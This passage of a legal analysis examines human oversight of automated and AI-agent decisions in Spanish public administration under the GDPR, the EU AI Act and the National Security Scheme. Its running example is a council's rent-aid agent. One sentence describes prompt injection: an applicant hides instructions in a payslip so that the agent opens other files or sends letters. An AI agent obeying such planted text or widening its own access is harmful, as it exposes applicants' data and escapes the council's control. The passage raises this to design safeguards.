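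Explanations do not reliably help reviewers either. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more when they came with a simple, easily readable explanation. A 2023 study found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. The EDPS reports both findings and acknowledges that they conflict. Whether explanations help is a pressing question for agents, because the drafts they produce are more persuasive than a rating. A fluent draft that cites Ana's payslip and the correct article of the bylaw looks like the work of a colleague who has read the file. The experiments described here did not test such drafts.

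### RisCanvi and VioGén

Officials can depart from the risk assessment in two well-known Spanish systems, RisCanvi and VioGén. Those using RisCanvi disagree with it in 3.2 per cent of assessments, according to the journalists Saura and Aragó, cited by Agudo and colleagues. VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again, and the police base her protection on the result. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases.

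A study published in 2015 found that only 18 per cent of inmates whom RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, a figure officials do not see when they use the tool. That figure covers only inmates rated high risk, while the 3.2 per cent covers all assessments, including those of inmates rated low or medium risk, so the two together do not show that officials accept advice that is wrong four times out of five. "High risk" also need not mean that reoffending is more likely than not. If 9 per cent of all inmates reoffended, a group in which 18 per cent did would be twice as risky as average.

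Agudo and colleagues contrast the low obedience in their laboratory with the 96.8 per cent agreement in Catalan prisons and call for research into the gap. Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The laboratory figure is the share of people who accepted advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, while the prison figure is the share of all advice that officials accepted, and much of that advice may have been reasonable.

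Procedure can also discourage officials from changing an automated estimate. When a Catalan official modifies a RisCanvi estimate, a different person has to validate the change, but confirming the estimate requires no validation. In VioGén, the rules in force at the time of the audit let officers raise the risk level but not lower it. That restriction is easy to defend, because a woman can be killed if her risk is underestimated. But it also means that some of the 95 per cent may be officers who thought the level was too high and could not lower it.

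The Interior Ministry replaced VioGén with VioGén 2 at the beginning of 2025, so the audit describes the earlier version. The 18 per cent figure for RisCanvi is more than a decade old and should not serve as an estimate of how well the tool predicts today.

### Why a low override rate proves little

In a hypothetical example, a council uses a program to propose outcomes in 1,000 rent-aid cases, and 50 of the proposals (5 per cent) are wrong. Officials review every case and catch 40 per cent of the errors, so they correct 20 and leave 30. They change none of the correct proposals, so their override rate is 2 per cent.

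The same rate can come from very different departments:

| Illustration: 1,000 cases, 20 changes | Wrong proposals | Errors corrected | Correct proposals spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 40% of errors | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Good program, perfect reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers change cases at random | 50 | 1 | 19 | 68 |

A manager could not distinguish these departments by override rate alone. In the last row, where the reviewers change 20 files without reading any, they would on average catch one error and spoil 19 correct proposals, so the council would do better without them. A low rate does not show whether the advice is good or officials accept it blindly, and a high rate would be as ambiguous. For Article 22, the rate can be a reason to investigate, but a regulator would have to look at what the officials saw and did.

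To learn more, the council needs cases whose right answer it already knows. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends regularly planting artificial errors and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that nobody affected by a decision is harmed. It also recommends periodically testing staff without the system, recording and analysing every override, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 per cent. For decisions with legal effects, it recommends more than one independent reviewer. This is close to impossible for a council with two caseworkers if it applies to every rent-aid refusal.

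Small samples also limit what these checks can show. If a council plants 20 errors and its officials catch 8, the observed detection rate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. An audit of 100 of the 1,000 decisions would find about three of the 30 remaining errors. Those three may be enough to reveal a wrong income ceiling in the code, since that mistake would affect many files in the same way. The other 27 people would get no correction unless somebody reviewed their cases.

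The EDPS checklist also proposes making override frequency a performance indicator. This is risky if the indicator becomes a target, because officials required to override the program in 5 per cent of cases, for example, will do so even when its results are sound.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks the usual rules on human oversight make matters worse. In a 2022 article, he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it acceptable for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

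The promise of human review could lead the invented council to make a worse purchase. Suppose its members would have rejected a program that gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, but bought it because the vendor assured them that an official would check every proposal. They end up with 30 wrong decisions after review. A program with an error rate of 2 per cent would have produced 20 without any reviewers.

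Green would replace this model with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification, and the algorithm would need democratic approval.

Regulators now share some of Green's doubts about human oversight. In its 2025 paper the EDPS rejects the use of oversight as a safety net for defective algorithms, and its later checklist advises against putting a system into production if it frequently needs human intervention to avoid harm. Levitina cites Green among the researchers who doubt that oversight is enough, and accepts that it can fail to protect people or even worsen the effect on them. She still thinks it can be improved, and argues that controllers should set qualifications and performance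 standards for reviewers and keep evaluating their work. Some evidence supports her, since research cited by the EDPS found that exposure to system failures during training can reduce automation bias, though the improvement may not last through a year of routine work.

Green's first claim also looks too strong for the evidence gathered since. Most of Agudo's participants did not follow the wrong advice, and the Dutch civil servants trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted an expert. Reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors are a mediocre safeguard, but 20 people receive the right decision because of them. These points do not refute his second claim. A council can overrate its reviewers even if they are of some use, and the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that it would overrate them most where discrimination is concerned.

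Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Evidence about error rates does not affect the argument for a reserve of humanity based on legal authority and accountability. Green's concern about responsibility does affect it, because an official can end up answering for a system that she neither chose nor understands. Agudo and colleagues likewise observe that people praise the algorithm when it succeeds and blame the human when it fails. Spanish law limits the official's financial risk. Under Law 40/2015, Ana would claim compensation from the council, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted with intent or gross negligence. Disciplinary proceedings and damage to the official's career are harder to guard against, and the EDPS recommends that organisations look for the root cause of a failure before they look for a culprit.

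Green's objection is strongest when applied to the decision to buy a program. Neither the GDPR nor Article 41 requires a council to show, before using a program, that officials can spot its mistakes. A council could test this anyway by running the program on a few hundred cases that officials have already decided and counting how many of its errors a different group of officials notices. A village with thirty applications a year cannot do this alone, but the provincial councils, which already provide technical services to small municipalities, could run the test once for all the towns that use the same software.

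## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates human oversight from an earlier stage than the GDPR, starting with the design of the software. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 requires the deployer, here usually the public administration using the system, to assign oversight to people who can carry it out. Neither duty covers all administrative software, and in July 2026 the EU postponed both until December 2027 at the earliest.

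### Which administrative software counts as AI

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 therefore excludes systems, such as the rent-aid program, that only execute rules defined entirely by people.

Some programs without machine learning still count as AI. The same recital includes logic-based approaches that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge, so an expert system that combines several hundred housing rules could qualify. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude basic data processing and very simple statistical predictions, so it is debatable whether a short scoring formula qualifies. A council can also bring a fixed-rule program within the Act by connecting it to a model that reads payslips,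 because the combined system then infers the income figure.

This definition depends on a system's technology, regardless of the harm the system could cause. Article 14 would therefore not apply to a fixed-rule program, even if a wrong income ceiling led it to refuse hundreds of people. The Spanish rules and the GDPR would still apply, but they do not require the developer to design for oversight.

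### Which uses are high-risk

For public administration, "high-risk" mostly means a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Recital 58 includes housing assistance among these benefits, so an AI system that assesses applications for housing assistance falls under point 5(a).

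Other points cover school admissions and marking, selecting and monitoring staff (including public employees), sorting emergency calls, and helping judges interpret facts and law. In migration, the list includes risk assessments and help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications. In policing, it includes estimates of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime or reoffending. VioGén and RisCanvi make such estimates, so the list covers them if their statistical methods count as AI.

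Annex III does not list café terrace licences, parking fines or most choices about whom to inspect. Recital 59 also keeps the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities out of the policing category. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives scoring tools for permits and licences as an example of AI outside the high-risk category whose biases can restrict people's rights. Deployers may now exceptionally process sensitive data to find and correct such biases, under strict conditions, but nobody has to look for them, so a café owner whose licence depends on a model has less protection than Ana.

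### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The exemption covers systems that do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
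- prepare for an assessment.

An AI system listed in Annex III that profiles people never qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption from high-risk classification. Without this rule, a vendor could claim the exemption for almost any risk score by calling it "preparatory", since an official always takes some further step. But a prediction about a person can shape the official's view of them before the official opens the file.

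The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, although it has a commercial interest in the answer. It must document its assessment before it markets the system, and national authorities can ask to see that assessment. It must also register the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### Four systems in a housing department

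| System | What it does | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | Recognises which of Ana's files is the payslip and which is the lease | Not high-risk, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Eligibility scorer | Estimates how likely it is that she qualifies, or that she misstated her income | High-risk, because it assesses eligibility and profiles her |
| Drafting assistant | Improves the wording of a decision that an official has already reached | Not high-risk, unless it also proposes the outcome |
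| Case-handling agent | Gathers evidence, weighs it and drafts or sends the decision | High-risk |

The drafting assistant is the hardest to classify because officials can use it in two ways. They can type "refuse, income above the ceiling" and receive only the wording for that decision, or they can upload the whole file, ask for a decision and receive an assessment of eligibility.

A vendor's claim that the agent only performs preparatory tasks would be unconvincing in Ana's case, because choosing between 14,200 and 15,600 euros settles whether she qualifies, even if an official signs the result. The agent arguably also profiles her, since it evaluates her economic situation.

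The council can also become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A council that set up a general office assistant to decide on rent aid would probably fall under this rule. Under the amended article, the original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have a strong reason to include that condition in their terms, and the council would then have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

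### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 lists five abilities that human overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider makes each one technically possible, and the deployer makes it possible in the workplace. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests practical measures in a non-binding guide. One of the guide's examples is a system that proposes financial aid for poor families, which is similar to Ana's case.

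| Ability | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Explain what it can do and where it fails | Train staff and watch for anomalies |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Supply a way to test for it | Test the officials who will use the system |
| Interpret the output | Show what lies behind each proposal | Check that officials can follow it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Build in the means to do so | Give officials the authority and time |
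| Intervene or stop | Supply a stop control that halts the system safely | Decide who uses it and how cases continue |

In AESIA's example, officials receive plain-language information to help them understand the system. It covers whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurately it predicts social exclusion and whether it treats similar families alike. The comparison between families is particularly useful for detecting discrimination.

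The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. That is a modest aim, given how often people in experiments missed wrong advice. AESIA goes further and proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately makes a wrong suggestion, such as an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because an error planted in a live system could lead to a wrong decision. The EDPS instead recommends planting errors regularly, with safeguards for the people affected. AESIA's approach is safer for applicants, but officials who know they are being tested probably read more carefully than usual, so the results may overstate how well they catch errors in their normal work.

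For interpretation, the agency recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the outcome to change. For example, an official might read that Ana would qualify if the payslip included a one-off bonus of 600 euros. A language model can easily write such an explanation, but it may not describe what led the model to its answer.

When an official overrides the system, AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the official decided. The power to reverse an output is most useful before the council notifies the applicant of the decision, because reversal is harder afterwards. Under Law 39/2015, the council can generally revoke an unlawful refusal within the limitation period. If the software wrongly granted the aid, however, the council normally has to go through a formal review or ask a court to annul the decision.

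AESIA also wants every system, however autonomous, to have a mechanism for switching it off immediately and a plan for continuing its work. Switching off an agent doesn't suspend legal deadlines. If the agent has just asked Ana for a document, her ten days to reply keep running, and somebody has to receive her answer.

Article 26 adds duties that apply between these interventions. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. It must also keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. That is short for an administration, since a court case about Ana's refusal could easily last longer.

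### Capacity to oversee, not a decision in every case

None of this requires an official to decide Ana's case. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures suited to its risk, autonomy and context. Point 5(a) of Annex III even refers to systems that grant or revoke benefits. A council could let a high-risk system refuse applications alone and still comply with Article 14 if a trained supervisor follows its results, reverses individual refusals and can stop it. Whether the council may do so also depends on Article 22 of the GDPR and on Spanish law.

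AESIA recommends more than Article 14 requires. For most high-risk uses, even at high volume, its guide prefers a human in the loop to a human "on the loop", which AESIA uses to mean someone who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. In its family-aid example, an official validates each amount. However, the guide's introduction acknowledges that human participation in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The recommendation is sensible for refusals of aid, where a late correction may not save someone's tenancy, but a council would not breach Article 14 merely by departing from this advice.

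The text of Article 14 supports this reading, because it requires people to act in each case for one kind of system. Under Article 14(5), a deployer cannot act or make a decision based on remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match. If the legislators had wanted an official to confirm every benefit decision, they could have used similar words elsewhere in the article.

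Under the Act, if a municipal stadium could lawfully compare faces in the crowd with photographs of banned visitors, two people would have to confirm a match "separately" before staff removed anyone. "Separately" implies that the second person should not just approve the first one's answer. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

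A search through fifty photographs is still identification, so the two-person rule applies. The Act leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be, such as by comparing Ana's face with her own identity card. AESIA's explanation of the scope could mislead the stadium's operator, because it describes identification as a search of a complete database and treats a search within a limited group as something else, which it calls "recognition".

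### Telling people and assessing the impact

Under Article 26(11), a deployer must inform people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, even if an official makes the final decision. Ana would therefore learn about an eligibility scorer that Article 41 of Law 40/2015 does not cover and that might otherwise not appear in her file. Article 86 gives her a separate right to an explanation. The police follow the notice rules of Directive 2016/680, which allow them to withhold more information.

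Article 27 also requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This requirement covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

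For rent aid, the council would have to consider applicants with irregular incomes or several employers, whose payslips a model is more likely to misread. It would also have to describe the caseworkers' role. This is the closest the Act comes to the institutional oversight Ben Green proposes, but the council does not have to prove that its officials catch errors.

The 2026 amendments reduce the paperwork. If the council has already dealt with a point in its data protection impact assessment, it can refer to the relevant section or copy it, and the European Commission's AI Office must prepare a questionnaire to help. Reusing that assessment carries some risk, because it may cover in detail who can open Ana's payslip but include very little about families whom the model wrongly excludes.

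### How the duties fit agents

The Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that produce decisions, so that definition includes an agent that handles rent aid. The disagreement is about what oversight should mean when software takes many steps in one case.

AESIA's preferred arrangement works well for a scorer that makes one proposal per application. An agent might take thirty steps on Ana's file, such as opening a register, reading a document or drafting a letter. Approving each step for 1,000 applications would mean 30,000 approvals, and officials would soon give them without checking. The continuous monitoring that Rystrøm and colleagues favour supports a supervisor's ability to intervene and stop the agent, but a supervisor following hundreds of files on a screen is unlikely to spot one misread payslip.

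Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to risk and autonomy, which leaves room to combine human approval with other controls. The most defensible reading is that a person should approve the few steps that affect someone's rights or are hard to undo, while the council restricts and monitors the rest. AESIA's guide adds that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs.

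Article 14 refers to interpreting and reversing a system's "output", but an agent's decisive error may come much earlier. If the agent searched the tax register for the wrong year, its final draft could be clear and well reasoned but wrong. An overseer who sees only the draft can't interpret it correctly in any useful sense, so the oversight duty should extend to a readable record of the agent's steps. Neither the Act nor AESIA's guide specifies how detailed that record must be.

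### When the duties start

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to AESIA's guide, one of the missing standards, on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in preparation in December 2025. The amended Article 113 sets the starting dates, and the amended Article 111 contains a transitional rule for older systems.

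| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices, and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

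An eligibility scorer that first comes onto the market in March 2028 must comply from the start. If a council has used a scorer since 2025 and its design does not change significantly, the council and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A significant design change after 2 December 2027 ends this grace period. The rule is stricter for public bodies than for private companies, which have no final date for unchanged older systems.

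According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, the grace period depends on the date when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market. A council could thus buy a scorer in 2029 and still benefit if the provider lawfully sold the first one in 2027 and has kept the design unchanged. This creates an incentive to buy old designs. The grace period will probably help AI agents less, because their suppliers often replace the underlying language model, and a new model may well be a significant change.

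The council already has a weaker duty under the amended Article 4, which requires it to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The lapsed Spanish bill and enforcement

Spain still lacks the law meant to organise enforcement of the AI Act. The Government's bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), was published in June 2026 and would have put AESIA in charge of AI in public benefits, education and employment. The data protection authorities would have supervised AI in migration, and the General Council of the Judiciary would have supervised it in policing and the courts.

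Chapter IV of the bill applied only to the state public sector, so it would not have covered Ana's council. State bodies would have had to publish up-to-date information about their use of AI, and an inventory would have listed the AI systems involved in electronic procedures, with at least the provider, deployer and category of each. The wide exceptions included systems for detecting benefit fraud, and tax-fraud systems could be listed only in terms compatible with secrecy. The inventory would therefore have been least informative about fraud-detection systems, which are the hardest for people to discover for themselves.

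Each state body would also have appointed an AI delegate, a career official or permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge, to develop internal policies and advise on impact assessments. The chapter did not require a person to make individual decisions.

The bill treated public and private deployers differently. A company that failed to assign oversight to competent people would have risked a fine of up to 7.5 million euros, or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover if higher. A town council would have received a formal warning for the same failure and, where appropriate, an order to correct the problem, and its employees could have faced disciplinary proceedings. The AI Act lets member states decide whether to fine public bodies. Fines would only have transferred money between public bodies, but a warning gives a council little reason to act quickly unless the accompanying order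 is specific.

González Senosiain (2026) reports in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* that the bill lapsed when the Government dissolved parliament in October. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counts 89 government bills that were pending at the time. The election of 29 November does not revive them, and parliament will debate them again only if they are reintroduced. Spain's 1997 statute on the Government bars a caretaker cabinet from sending bills to parliament, so a new government bill has to wait for a new government, although parliamentary groups can table their own.

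In the meantime, it is unclear who can enforce the Act against a Spanish council. The Government wrote in the bill's explanatory part that only a statute can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA can publish guidance, but without such a statute it has no clear basis for penalising a breach. The data protection agency keeps its powers under the GDPR, and the administrative courts can still annul an unlawful decision.

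The AI Office has exclusive power over some suppliers, mainly those that build a system on their own general-purpose model, such as a large AI company that sells an agent. That power does not cover a council that only uses the agent. This gap has few consequences for human oversight before the duties begin, but by 2 December 2027, councils that introduce new high-risk systems will need an authority to which they can send their impact assessments.

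## What the National Security Scheme requires

The National Security Scheme (ENS), Spain's security rules for public-sector computer systems, already applies to the council's rent-aid software, whether or not that software counts as AI. The scheme dates from 2010, and its current version is BOE's *Real Decreto 311/2022, de 3 de mayo* (2022). Its 41 articles and 73 security measures protect five "dimensions" of information and services: confidentiality, integrity, traceability, authenticity and availability. The official English translation, BOE's *Royal Decree 311/2022, of 3 May, regulating the National Security Framework* (2022), uses "Framework" instead of "Scheme".

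### Whom the scheme binds

The decree covers the entire public sector as Law 40/2015 defines it. It therefore binds ministries, regions and villages, as well as council-owned companies, which Article 41 of that law does not cover.

The scheme also applies to private companies contracted to provide services or solutions that a public body needs to exercise its powers. This covers a firm that runs the rent-aid agent for the council, and the tender documents must require the firm to show that its systems comply. The same requirement extends to the firm's own suppliers as far as the risk analysis makes it necessary. That would normally include whoever hosts the language model, because the model receives Ana's payslip.

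Under a separate measure for cloud services, the supplier's systems must comply with the ENS or with a guide from the National Cryptologic Centre (CCN), the state body that coordinates the technical response to cyberattacks on the public sector. From the medium category upwards, the service also needs a certificate. The council is still fully responsible for the risks of any outside service it uses.

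### Does the scheme require a person to decide?

No provision of the decree requires a person to decide an administrative case or approve a refusal. Article 17 limits access to authorised "users, processes, devices or other information systems", and limits the functions each may perform, so the drafters expected software to act as well as people. The council could authorise an agent to refuse applications, give it only the access it needs and record what it does. Ana's refusal could then comply with the whole decree even if no official had read her file. The obstacle would be Article 22 of the GDPR or another rule on decisions.

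It is broadly accurate to say that the ENS requires identified, authorised and accountable actors rather than human ones. But the decree does reserve some acts to people, and they all concern control over the system:

- Only staff with the power to do so may grant, change or withdraw access rights.
- Only authorised staff may edit the security configuration or carry out maintenance.
- The security officer, a post that the scheme creates, must sign the list of measures that apply to the system.
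- From the medium category, the security officer must approve high-risk changes before they take effect.
- From the medium level, critical tasks need two or more people.

Under the ENS, an agent could therefore refuse Ana's application, but it could not give itself access to another register to look for evidence against her.

A system can also satisfy the ENS and still produce wrong decisions. Under the decree, information has "integrity" if nobody has altered it without authorisation, which doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. If an authorised agent misreads the payslip and records the wrong income, the entry is false but still has integrity.

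### Rating the rent-aid system

The decree classifies systems as basic, medium or high category, depending on the harm a security incident could do. Those responsible for the information and the service rate each security dimension, and the security officer then determines the category.

A dimension is low if an incident would cause limited harm, such as a nuisance that the council could easily put right. It is medium if the harm would be serious, for example significant and hard to repair, or if the incident would lead to a material breach of the law. It is high if somebody could suffer grave harm that is difficult or impossible to repair. The system's category matches the level of its highest dimension.

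The decree does not rate rent aid. A plausible assessment would look like this:

| Dimension | What it protects | Possible incident | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people see the information | Payslips and a child's disability records leak | Medium |
| Integrity | Nobody alters information without authorisation | An intruder changes the income of dozens of applicants | Medium |
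| Traceability | Each action leads back to the person or process behind it | The council cannot establish who changed the figures | Medium |
| Authenticity | People and data are what they claim to be | Somebody issues a false decision in the council's name | Medium |
| Availability | Authorised users have access when they need it | The system fails for two days and staff work on paper | Low |

This makes the rent-aid system medium. The confidentiality rating is the most open to dispute. If the applicants include a woman hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked address could lead to her death, which would justify a high rating. The council could then treat the whole system as high or, if it can separate the sensitive files cleanly, move them into a subsystem with its own level.

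A high rating for confidentiality would not raise the ratings for the other dimensions, but several measures that affect human control depend on the traceability or authenticity rating, whatever the system's category. The council sets those ratings itself, and has less to do if they are low. If it rated both dimensions low, for example, it would not have to link the agent's account to a particular person.

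The council must repeat the assessment every year, and sooner if the criteria behind it change significantly. If an agent replaces a fixed-rule program that only compares two numbers, that is a good reason to repeat the assessment early, because the agent introduces a risk the program did not have. An applicant could hide instructions to the model in the text of a payslip, and an agent that followed them might open other people's files or send letters.

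### The measures that affect human control

| Measure | Lowest level | Added at medium | Added at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (org.4) | Formal approval of new applications, links and outside services | Nothing | Nothing |
| Identification (op.acc.1) | A unique identifier for each user or process | A known person behind the identifier | Nothing |
| Access rights (op.acc.4) | No access without express permission | Nothing | Nothing |
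| Separation of tasks (op.acc.3) | Not required | Two or more people for critical tasks | Nobody combines audit or supervision with another function |
| Change management (op.exp.5) | Not required | Registration, testing and risk analysis of changes | A way to reverse each change |
| Activity log (op.exp.8) | Who acted, when, on what and with what result | Periodic review, a retention period and restricted access | Automatic analysis |
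| Electronic signature (mp.info.3) | Any legally recognised type | Qualified certificates, where the signature uses certificates | A second proof of identity |
| Time stamps (mp.info.4) | Not required | Not required | Qualified time stamps on possible evidence |
| Monitoring (op.mon.3) | Automatic collection of security events | Correlation of those events | Detection of anomalous behaviour |
| Audit | Self-assessment | Certification audit | The system manager may suspend a seriously deficient system |

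The requirements for authorisation, change management, monitoring and audit depend on the system's category, while those for the other measures depend on the levels of particular security dimensions. The measures are minimums, but the council can replace one with another if it documents that the substitute protects at least as well and the security officer approves. The decree does not mention AI agents, so applying these measures to them involves some interpretation.

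### Four roles

The decree separates four responsibilities. One person sets the security requirements for the information and another sets those for the service. The security officer decides how to meet these requirements and checks that they are met. The system manager implements the security measures and supervises daily operation. The system manager and the security officer must be different people, and neither may be the other's superior. In exceptional cases, an authority that lacks the staff can depart from this rule if it takes other measures to compensate.

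In the rent-aid example, the head of housing might be responsible for both the information and the service, the head of IT might manage the system, and the security officer would have to come from outside the IT department. Villages can adopt a common security policy drawn up by the province or district, if that body takes responsibility for the security of their systems.

These roles do not include the competent body or replace the bodies that Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires. The same official may hold several of these posts, but each has different duties. As the person responsible for the service, the head of housing must specify how much protection it needs, but that role does not require her to check whether the agent interprets the term "bonus" correctly.

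In a ministry, the people in these roles can be far removed from individual cases. BOE's *Orden CNU/1383/2025, de 1 de diciembre* (2025) sets the security policy of the Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities. It creates a committee of the people responsible for information, services and systems, with the security officer as secretary. Data protection officers attend but do not vote, to protect their independence. The committee normally meets once a year, with extra meetings after serious incidents or when new guidelines are needed. It can set policy on agents but cannot supervise them from day to day. Daily supervision therefore falls to the system manager, while supervising the content of decisions falls to someone the ENS does not name.

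### Authorising the agent

Under org.4, the council needs a formal process for authorising each part of a system, whatever the system's category. The listed items that matter most for an agent are putting an application into production, connecting it to other systems, and using outside services. The person who approves the agent should therefore know which registers it can access and which company runs the model. The decree does not require a new approval for each case.

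The same measure applies to less formal uses of AI. Procedural law may let an official have a chatbot draft a decision, as Huergo Lora argues. But if the council has not authorised the chatbot, an official who pastes Ana's payslip into it creates a security problem, even if the official checks the draft carefully.

For systems in the medium category and above, a further measure prohibits any exchange of information with another system unless someone has expressly authorised it. The council must also document what passes through each connection. An agent that can choose its own tools must choose from a list that people have approved.

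### Can an agent hold an identity?

An agent can have its own account. The identification measure requires a unique identifier for each "entity, user or process" that enters the system, so that the council knows what rights each one has and what it has done. The decree's glossary defines a process as an organised set of activities that yields a product or service, which sounds more like a workflow than a program. In the access measures, however, the word has to include running software, because the rules on credentials refer to a "person, machine or process" and a workflow cannot hold a password.

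At the medium level of traceability or authenticity and above, a reinforcement requires the system manager and the security officer to be able to identify the person associated with each user, and that person's responsibilities. The reinforcement mentions only users, but it probably covers an agent's account too, because the basic measure presents identifying processes as part of identifying the system's users. A supplier could argue that an agent's account needs no person behind it, but that reading would exempt the accounts whose activity is hardest to attribute.

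Article 24 also requires systems of every category to keep activity records that make it possible to identify "the person who acts" at any time. A reasonable reading is that a log may show an agent as the actor, provided that the council can say which person is behind it, since Article 17 lets processes have access and the glossary defines traceability as tracing actions to "a person or process". A literal reading of Article 24 could rule out an agent that works overnight while nobody is logged in, but it is hard to reconcile with those two provisions.

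The decree gives no criteria for choosing that person. The technician who created the account is a poor choice if she knows nothing about rent aid and has no power to stop the agent. The head of the unit that uses the agent is usually a better choice, but being the associated person does not make her the author of every decision. The competent body is still responsible for Ana's refusal, and the council for any damage the refusal causes. Under Article 24, the purpose of unique identification is to correct conduct and, where appropriate, hold somebody accountable, which has to be a person because an agent cannot be disciplined.

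An agent should not work through a caseworker's account. Her credentials must remain under her exclusive control, and anyone with several roles needs a separate identifier for each. If the agent used her login, the log would attribute its actions to her, and the council would find it almost impossible to prove which files she had personally considered.

At every level, the decree prohibits access that nobody has expressly authorised and limits privileges to the minimum needed, so an agent's rights should go no further than its task. An agent that compares Ana's income with the ceiling has to read her tax record but has no reason to change it, and an agent that only drafts decisions does not need permission to issue them. When the council retires an agent, it must disable the agent's account but keep it for as long as the council needs to trace what the agent did.

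### Two people for critical tasks

Separation of tasks is the closest the ENS comes to a human-in-the-loop requirement. Where confidentiality, integrity, traceability or authenticity is rated medium or higher, the council must organise access so that critical tasks need two or more people. This is meant to prevent a single authorised person from abusing their rights.

The decree does not define "critical tasks". Its more specific rules concern how the system is run. Wherever possible, the people who develop it should not also operate it, and those who authorise its use should not also control that use. On this basis, the measure mainly covers acts such as changing the income ceiling in the code or giving an agent new rights. It would not normally cover deciding on a single application.

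The wording still allows a council to go further. It could classify as critical any payment above a certain amount, or the cancellation of aid to many families at once. Two people would then have to take part. An official and an agent would not be enough, because the text requires "persons", which here does not include processes.

Automation can also remove an existing separation of duties. Without software, a case officer proposes a decision and somebody else takes it. If one official sets up and instructs the agent and also approves its output, she controls both stages. She could get a friend's application approved, and the log would show an agent's proposal followed by a human approval. A council with medium-rated dimensions should not let the person who approves the agent's drafts also instruct it.

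### Changes to the model

For systems in the medium category and above, the council must record each change request with enough information to leave the person authorising it in no doubt. It must test the change beforehand, if possible in an environment like the real one, and analyse whether it affects security. If the risk is high, the security officer must explicitly approve the change before it takes effect. For high-category systems, the council must also consider in advance how it could reverse the change.

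A new model, new instructions or a new tool should each count as a change under this measure. The council can't comply if the supplier changes the model without telling it, so the contract has to require notice. The obligatory tests cover security and the system's operation. They might not show that the new model treats a holiday bonus as regular income, unless the council adds test cases of that kind.

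In the basic category, the council has no change-management duty. It must still check that an application works correctly before putting it into service.

### Logs, signatures and time stamps

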